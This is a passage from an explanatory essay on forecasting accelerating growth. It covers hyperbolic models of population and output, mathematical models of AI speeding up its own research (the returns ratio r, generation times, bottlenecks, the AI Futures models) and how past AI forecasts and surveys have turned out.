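David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dealt with the randomness more carefully in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model of world output since 10,000 BCE, shocks have lasting effects, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, but the drift rises as the economy grows. A bad century therefore leaves a smaller economy, which then grows more slowly.

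Roodman's model gives a distribution of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. He read this as a sign that the process is unstable, not as a literal forecast, and showed that a similar model can end in collapse if growth also uses up a natural resource. Growth in recent decades was slower than the model predicted. Because the model includes randomness, some slow decades can be due to chance. This is realistic, but it also means that it takes a long time to show that the acceleration has ended.

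### Kurzweil's milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil argues that everything from evolution to computing is a single accelerating process, in which each stage produces tools that speed up the next. He calls this the "law of accelerating returns." In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how long ago each milestone occurred against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales. The milestones, which run from the origin of life to the personal computer, fall close to a straight line.

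A line like this is weak evidence, because the choice of axes partly creates it. If the gap to the next milestone is always a fixed fraction of the time before the present, the milestones must crowd together without limit at the present, whenever the author lives. People also remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so a list drawn up in 1900 would probably have converged on 1900. Kurzweil combined 15 lists by different compilers to answer the charge that he had picked the events himself. But nearly all of the compilers lived in the twentieth century, so the same events were recent for them.

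One of the lists came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. Modis argues that growth in nature follows S-curves, which rise almost exponentially at first, then slow down and level off at a ceiling. An S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential in early data. An ordinary S-curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the matching exponential, and the two percentages stay equal as it grows. For comparison, the population estimates of 1960 had a scatter of 7%.

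In 2002 Modis fitted an S-curve to 28 milestones and concluded that the pace of change was near its maximum and would soon fall. Continued acceleration should have produced five more milestones over the next twenty years. At the end of that period, Modis counted none and expected the next two around 2033 and 2078. This test could at least have supported Kurzweil's side, but the result depends on what Modis accepts as a milestone, and someone who counts recent AI systems as one would get a different result.

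Kurzweil replies to the S-curve argument that when one technology levels off, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Computing has followed this pattern so far. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed out that population growth had also continued through several technological revolutions, but it later slowed because people wanted fewer children. A succession of new technologies does not protect a trend from that kind of change.

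### Inventions made from inventions

Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues derive an acceleration from the way people invent, without fitting it to population data. In their equation new things arise from combinations of old ones. If M things exist now, then one step later there are:

M + (the sum, over every group size i from 1 to M, of αⁱ × the number of groups of that size)

The constant α is a small probability, so large groups are much less likely to yield anything than small ones. With α = 0.05, a single thing has a 5% chance per step of leading to a new variant, a pair has a 0.25% chance and a group of three has a 0.0125% chance. The sum simplifies to (1 + α)^M − 1.

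Suppose there are 10 things at the start. The first step adds, on average, 0.5 new things from modifying single things, 0.11 from the 45 pairs and 0.02 from larger groups, which brings the total to 10.6. The total is 11.3 and 12.0 after the next two steps, 20 after ten steps and 61 after twenty. The four steps after that bring it to 79, 127, 610 and about eight trillion.

The rule did not change before the jump. Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman used this property in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018) to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argued that the same process had been running for at least 200,000 years and was certain to end in an explosion. If so, historians don't need to find a special cause for the Industrial Revolution, such as coal or the printing press.

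Even someone who accepted the equation completely would need a very precise value of α to date the explosion. With α = 0.04 instead of 0.05, there are 16 things after ten steps instead of 20, a difference that a noisy historical record might easily hide. After twenty-four steps there are 41 instead of eight trillion, and the jump comes nine steps later.

The equation also assumes that somebody tries every combination, but 79 things can be combined in about 6 × 10²³ ways. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that growth is limited less by the supply of possible ideas than by people's capacity to turn them into something usable. If so, inventions can multiply only as fast as the people and equipment that test them, and the explosion in the equation need not occur in the economy.

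### One singularity, several sequels

If a fitted curve with a singularity really does describe the past, the process behind it must change before the date of the singularity, and the model will then no longer apply. Johansen and Sornette interpret their result as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, and they noted in 2001 that the change might already have begun. That inference was sound, since population growth had peaked three decades earlier.

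The curve does not determine what the new regime will be. Yakovenko and the physicist Sergei Kapitza started from the same hyperbola but removed the infinity in different ways. In Kapitza's version, the population keeps rising after the critical date and levels off at twice its size on that date. In Yakovenko's, it peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. Both curves nearly match the hyperbola for most of the past.

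Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's version because it requires the yearly increase in population to peak at the critical date, but that increase was already declining. This is a good objection, but his own curve also has problems. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) reports a population of 8.2 billion in 2024, growing by about 70 million a year, so the population has probably already passed the maximum of his curve. The curve's decline after 2030 mirrors its earlier rise only because he squared the time remaining, and no data have yet tested that decline.

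Demographers, who model births and deaths separately, expect a later peak. The United Nations projects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick project one of 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese news report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026). The projected dates are about 30 years apart, mainly because the two projections differ on how far birth rates will fall, which can't be predicted from two thousand years of hyperbolic growth.

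### Could AI restart the loop?

Some people see the failure of the hyperbola as a reason to expect a takeoff. For most of history, more food meant more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. The demographic transition, the shift to small families as countries grow richer, broke this loop because extra wealth no longer produced extra people. Machines such as tractors didn't restore it, because they replaced human muscle but didn't invent anything. AI systems that do research could restore it, because wealth would buy computers to run more artificial researchers, whose discoveries would create more wealth.

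This works only if the step from more wealth to more people is the only part of the model that stopped holding. Kremer's first assumption, that more people make technology improve faster, can be checked separately. The population is about 2.7 times what it was in 1960, so technology should now be improving about 2.7 times as fast. But worldwide output per person, a rough measure of technology, grew by around 3% a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 2% a year or less in recent decades.

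The number of researchers rose even more than the population. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research effort in the United States has increased more than twentyfold since the 1930s, without any lasting rise in productivity growth. Societies have therefore long paid for more researchers, through universities and salaries, and growth has been steady at best.

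That is evidence against the simple version of the argument, in which more researchers are enough. It doesn't rule out a version in which artificial researchers multiply much faster than human ones ever did, fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. A human researcher takes about twenty-five years to raise and train, while copying an AI system takes minutes once the hardware exists. How fast research effort would have to grow depends on the returns to that effort, which researchers have tried to estimate using models of AI research.

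A restarted loop would also break before growth became infinite, although the limit of 4% a year on human reproduction would no longer apply. The growth rate would depend on the slowest remaining step, perhaps building chip factories or running experiments that take a fixed amount of time. It could be far above anything in the historical record or only slightly above it.

Roodman's date of 2047 is based on an economy in which humans had all the ideas and, for most of the period, used their gains to support more children. A feedback loop made of computers and AI systems would have different constants, and the population of the year 1000 doesn't help estimate them. So although Roodman's date is close to Kurzweil's 2045, the two dates don't confirm each other or support a forecast of an AI takeoff in the 2040s.

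## Mathematical models of AI speeding up AI research

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for the growth of knowledge, partly to explain why economies had not grown faster as the number of researchers increased. Economists and AI researchers now use it to work out what would happen if AI systems did the research. Whether progress would speed up or slow down depends on a single ratio, and most estimates of that ratio are close to the value that separates the two outcomes.

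### The feedback equation

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets from a given amount of computing power, and let L be the labour that goes into improving it. Jones's equation is then:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ describes how the speed of progress changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make progress only 62% faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage by which the same researchers can improve it in a year.

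With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive β, progress slows down in percentage terms. But suppose AI systems take over all of the research, while the stock of computing power, C, stays the same. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. The equation becomes:

rate of improvement in A = k × A^λ × A^(1−β) = k × A^(1+λ−β)

Here k combines the constants, and the power of A is the growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β. In that case the extra AI labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates with no new hardware, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller than β, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, and if they are equal, A grows exponentially.

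Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Since β is positive, r is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is also when p is above 1.

The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. When both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubled every 12 months and efficiency every 10 months, r would be 1.2.

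Papers use the letter r for both quantities. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for the exponent p, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) uses it for λ/β. The two quantities always give the same result on whether progress accelerates, but their values can differ. For example, when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p is 1.1 and λ/β is 1.2.

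Ord points out that in this equation, more efficient software produces more AI researchers of the same ability, so he calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Ten doublings at three values of r

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes 12 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. That factor is 0.87 when r = 1.2 and 1.15 when r = 0.8, so the second doubling takes about 10.4 months in the first case and 13.8 months in the second.

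| r | Second doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | All ten doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 | 3.4 | 70 |
| 1.0 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 13.8 | 42 | 242 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take just under six years at r = 1.2 and about twenty years at r = 0.8. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 93 months, so the model has a finite-time singularity. At r = 0.8, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

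The ratio alone doesn't determine the pace. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is again 1.2, but the difference between λ and β is only 0.1, and the ten doublings take 90 months instead of 70.

### Growth without a singularity

If p is greater than 1, the equation's solution reaches infinity at a definite date, as the doomsday curve for population did. Ord attributes this to two modelling choices: raising A to a fixed power and treating improvement as continuous.

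Some formulas give faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from each other. A then grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, which is super-exponential but leaves A finite at every date. If the logarithm is raised to a power even slightly above 1, however, A becomes infinite at a finite date.

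Continuity matters more. An AI system can't contribute to the next round of research until somebody, or some other AI system, has designed it, trained it and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one round of the feedback loop the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however large the gains become. Ord proves that a process of this kind has a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

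- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many rounds.
- The gains add up without limit.

Large gains cannot produce a singularity if generation times shrink too slowly. If successive generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each gain is far larger than the last. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all fit into two years, and there is a singularity even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

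Ord illustrates this with a series that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the work of making computers faster, and the faster computers speed up the AI systems by the same factor. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, but every later one also takes ¼ year. Ten doublings take 5¼ years instead of just under 4, and there is no singularity. Computers still become 16 times as fast every year from then on, and after ten years they would be about 500 million times as fast as at the start.

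A minimum of about three months per cycle is realistic for some feedback loops, because training a leading AI model can, according to Chan and colleagues, take that long or longer. Other loops are much faster or slower. An AI system could rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, while developing a new chipmaking technology can take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

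He therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Growth would first be exponential, at the pace of human research, and then super-exponential as AI shortened the generation time. Once that time stopped falling, growth would become exponential again, but much faster than before, and finally it would level off. Even without these phases, a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of ordinary progress each year.

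The two versions of Solomonoff's series are identical for the first 3¾ years, so no measurement during that time could tell an observer which one was under way. Ord proves more generally that whether a process has a singularity depends on the entire relationship between capability and the rate of improvement, including at levels of capability nobody has reached yet. Strong returns later can offset weak returns now, and vice versa. Returns over a finite period therefore can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about that relationship.

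This result concerns growth to infinity, which almost nobody expects to happen physically, so it undermines forecasts less than it may seem to. Returns measured today are still evidence about the next few doublings, and Ord treats them that way. But the consequences of a takeoff depend on how many doublings occur before growth reaches a limit, and today's returns don't show where that limit is. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

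### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort in three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists other researchers' estimate of 0.83 for chess programs, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12.

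Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Chan and colleagues use these figures to estimate how long a tenfold acceleration would take. Each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before, and the growth rate is ten times its starting value after about nine doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the nine take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

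After that, AI would advance as much in five weeks as it now does in a year. The calculation assumes full automation at the start, no other bottlenecks and a constant r.

The λ value of 1.40 is odd, however, because Jones introduced this exponent to represent duplicated work, which requires it to be at most 1. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. With the same ratio r but λ reduced to 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. The conclusion still holds, but the difference shows that historical data constrain the ratio better than they constrain the pace.

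Estimates of the ratio r also have several problems. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields and those who don't publish. Most estimates measure the fall in computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, but the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the computing power needed to run each one. Most also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including these would raise r.

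The most serious problem is probably that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the apparent software progress may have depended on it. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for example, saves a great deal of computing power in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. If hardware stopped growing, as the model assumes, r could therefore be lower than the historical figures suggest. The tests of Wright's law had a similar weakness, because production grew smoothly in nearly all the data.

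### Two conditions instead of one

The standard equation measures all research labour in a single unit, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible and divides research into tasks instead. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks.

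An explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI systems to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks almost at once and then wait for humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks without supplying more labour.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The computing power needed for a fixed task has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff at leading laboratories has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

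Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software. He calculates from the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's test suite that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

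The capability figure assumes that real AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests. METR chose those tasks to measure AI systems, so they are not a sample of the work at an AI company. If long projects make up more of that work than of METR's tests, each doubling will automate less of it. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, a doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4.

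Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. One would also expect a figure near one half when the central estimate for the tighter condition is so close to the threshold. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

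The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning its true value would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

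Estimates of this rate differ widely. One that Tadepalli uses implies that software becomes about 3.2 times as efficient each year, and another implies a gain of only 9%. The lower figure counts only improvements that help equally at any scale of computing power. In the study it comes from, efficiency rose by a factor of 6,930 between 2012 and 2023, and such improvements account for a factor of only 2.6. Dividing by the same growth in research staff gives efficiency returns of about 1.4 for the higher estimate and 0.1 for the lower.

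### When humans still do part of the research

Companies will want to know whether the loop is already sustaining itself, long before AI does all of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the loop into links and measure each by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in human labour or hardware, if:

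(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

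Nobody has measured that response directly. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic employees' own estimate that AI made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. This works out to about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be increasing.

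### The complexity brake and other bottlenecks

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that a "complexity brake" would prevent runaway progress. In their view, the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress.

The standard equation already includes a brake of this kind, β. A positive β slows research, but it prevents acceleration only if it exceeds λ. Estimates of r also reflect any brake that operated during the period they cover, so the argument is not a separate reason to expect r to be below 1. The argument is stronger if the brake tightens as research advances, because the equation treats β as constant and estimates from past data would then overstate r. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, since computation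 has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

A shortage of computing power for experiments is a stronger objection. Researchers have to test their ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A million more AI researchers with no more chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not help in that case, because an experiment of a given size would need less computing power, but the largest training runs would grow and experiments would have to grow with them.

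The reply is that experiments may not have to grow so much. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and AI systems might do this better and also find methods suited to fixed hardware. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past improvements may have depended on ever larger training runs because companies expected larger runs and looked for methods that would benefit from them. The historical record can't show how successful a search for other methods would have been. An experiment that randomly assigned teams different amounts of labour and computing power could help answer this question, though it would be expensive.

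Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and humans did the rest at their usual speed, research would be ten times as fast. At 99%, it would be a hundred times as fast. The limit rises as the human share of the work shrinks, so research can keep accelerating if that share shrinks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model of software and hardware research in which sufficiently fast automation produces an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult.

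AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI steadily reduces the amount needed for one but can't improve the other. The total can fall by at most half. Progress would accelerate for a time and then slow again, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They think such spurts are likely because AI improves fastest on tasks where it can easily check its own results.

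Lack of data could have a similar effect. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results. An explosion could therefore make AI vastly better at AI research without making it equally good at everything else.

These objections are stronger against unlimited acceleration than against a large but temporary speed-up. Even if tasks that require humans eventually stopped the acceleration, a tenfold or hundredfold speed-up before then would be a takeoff in the ordinary sense.

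### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the whole sequence from today's programming tools to superintelligence. Its scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, relied on an earlier model that predicted superhuman programming ability by 2027 or 2028. The pseudonymous writer titotal criticised that model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

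One of titotal's main objections was to the curve for the time horizon. In one version of the model, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes six months, the time horizon becomes infinite within five years, whether AI systems start with tasks of one second or one hour. The choice of curve therefore largely determined the date, and titotal found little in the data to justify it. He also criticised how the model handled speed-ups from AI before full automation.

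The group defends such curves by arguing that AI systems will eventually outperform humans on tasks of every length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some point. Ord shows why an infinite time horizon may be less significant than it appears. It would mean only that an AI system reliably completed every task of the kind METR tests, just as an infinite average time between failures means only that a machine never breaks down.

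AI Futures (2025) replaced the model that December. The new model first predicts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. It then tracks how research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, improves. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of capability faster than the last. In others, the acceleration stops until more computing power becomes available. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three.

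The new model moved the group's median date for full automation of programming three to five years later. AI Futures attributed this more to changes in the model, mainly in how it treats automated research, than to new evidence about AI. Three months later, AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, had moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

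Thomas Kwa criticizes the replacement too. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he objects that the model has 33 parameters, and that the one determining whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon, and in it AI never takes over all of the research. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and in most simulations research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Unlike the standard model with fixed hardware, it assumes that companies keep adding computing power and staff, so growth on this scale doesn't require r to be above 1.

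In its most recent update, the AI Futures group acknowledges that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". The group now also estimates the arrival of the Automated Coder from company revenue and from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of the uplift method uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2, assumes that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expects the Automated Coder to arrive when uplift reaches 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If present uplift is only 1.2, reaching 20 takes 33 months.

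All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo has become somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but the same few people chose the inputs for every method. AI Futures says they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before he set his inputs for uplift.

The update also simulates the training of each new model instead of letting software improvements take effect at once. This made the predicted takeoffs somewhat slower, which is consistent with Ord's analysis of generation time.

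### A threshold in the middle of the estimates

Most published ranges for r include both 0.8 and 1.2. Ten doublings take 242 months at r = 0.8, where progress slows down, and 70 months at r = 1.2, where it becomes explosive. Few other quantities in technological forecasting have a threshold so close to the best estimate.

The threshold at r = 1 matters most to people who want a yes or no answer. In the worked example, ten doublings take 116 months at r = 1.01 and 124 months at r = 0.99. The two forecasts are almost the same for the first ten years, but reporting only whether r is above 1 makes them look contradictory, because only the first leads to an explosion. The number of months is more informative, though it still varies by a factor of more than three across the plausible range.

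Changing one estimate can also reverse the conclusions of the best calibrations. In Tadepalli's model, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would turn the central case from an explosion into a slowdown. Using an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% per point, and the 9% they calculated is above it. But research inputs may also be growing faster now, which would raise the threshold again.

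Early observations would not quickly show whether r is above or below 1. The first two doublings take 22 months at r = 1.2 and 26 months at r = 0.8, a gap that errors in measuring efficiency could easily hide. The gap is clear after five doublings, which take 46 months at r = 1.2 and 81 months at r = 0.8. But if r is 1.2, software is by then 32 times as efficient as at the start, and the next five doublings will take less than two years.

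Farmer and Lafond could check their error ranges for technology costs against thousands of past forecasts. METR thinks a similar test of its own model is probably infeasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

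## How past forecasts about AI turned out

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when AI would reach various milestones, and enough of those dates have passed to show where forecasters tend to go wrong. They have predicted test scores a year ahead fairly well and the dates of breakthroughs much worse. Their forecasts about money and public opinion have been sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

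### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, searched the literature for predictions about AI and found 257 made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, so most of the predictors had to be badly wrong.

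Experts made 62 of these predictions, and journalists, writers and other non-experts made 33. About a third of the expert predictions (21) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts.

A date about twenty years away is convenient for a researcher because it is close enough to make the work seem relevant and distant enough that nobody will check it during the researcher's career. But the habit of choosing such dates doesn't prove any particular prediction wrong, and someone who said in 2010 that human-level AI would arrive in 2030 may still be right.

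Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular explanation, the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed in 2007. Under this law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after the expected death, about 17% would fall that close, so the data hardly support the law.

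All 15 failed predictions gave dates that were too early, but they would have done so even if most predictors had guessed too late. Until someone builds human-level AI, a prediction can fail only when its date passes, so the failures can't show whether predictors are generally too optimistic. A fairer test uses questions on which forecasts can prove too high or too low, such as what score AI systems will reach on a given benchmark by a given day.

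### Surveys of researchers

People who expect AI soon may be more likely to publish a date, which would bias any collection of published predictions. Surveys reduce this problem by putting the same question to a large group. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports the answers of 352 of them, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061.

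When Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, the forecast date was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that it was 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The date had changed by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but it moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but a shift this large suggests that many researchers had not expected the recent progress.

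The wording of the question affected the forecasts much more than the year of the survey did. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. In 2023, the combined forecast for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the one for tasks, although the two should be close because occupations consist of tasks. Respondents' answers also implied later dates when they were asked how probable the outcome was by a given year than when they were asked for the year in which it would reach a given probability. Treating any one of these dates as the researchers' settled opinion would therefore be a mistake.

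A newer survey also needs careful interpretation. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as they do. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date.

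The median date of 2050, however, assumes that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the two answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s.

### Test scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have resolved. Four of these were about AI's results in tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

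| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters underestimated AI progress in all four cases, but these errors are not independent, since rapid progress in language models would have caused all of them. The forecasters overestimated progress in two other technologies. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually captured.

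In an earlier tournament, forecasters also erred in both directions within AI itself, underestimating progress on benchmarks but overestimating the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 that had clearly resolved by June 2023. About 70% of the forecasts were better than a guess that treated all outcomes as equally likely. But the average score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions of the same type, so AI was harder to forecast than most subjects.

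Forecasters did better over a single year. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the 421 participants with the results. The table sometimes gives two starting values because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record around the time people were making their forecasts.

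| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
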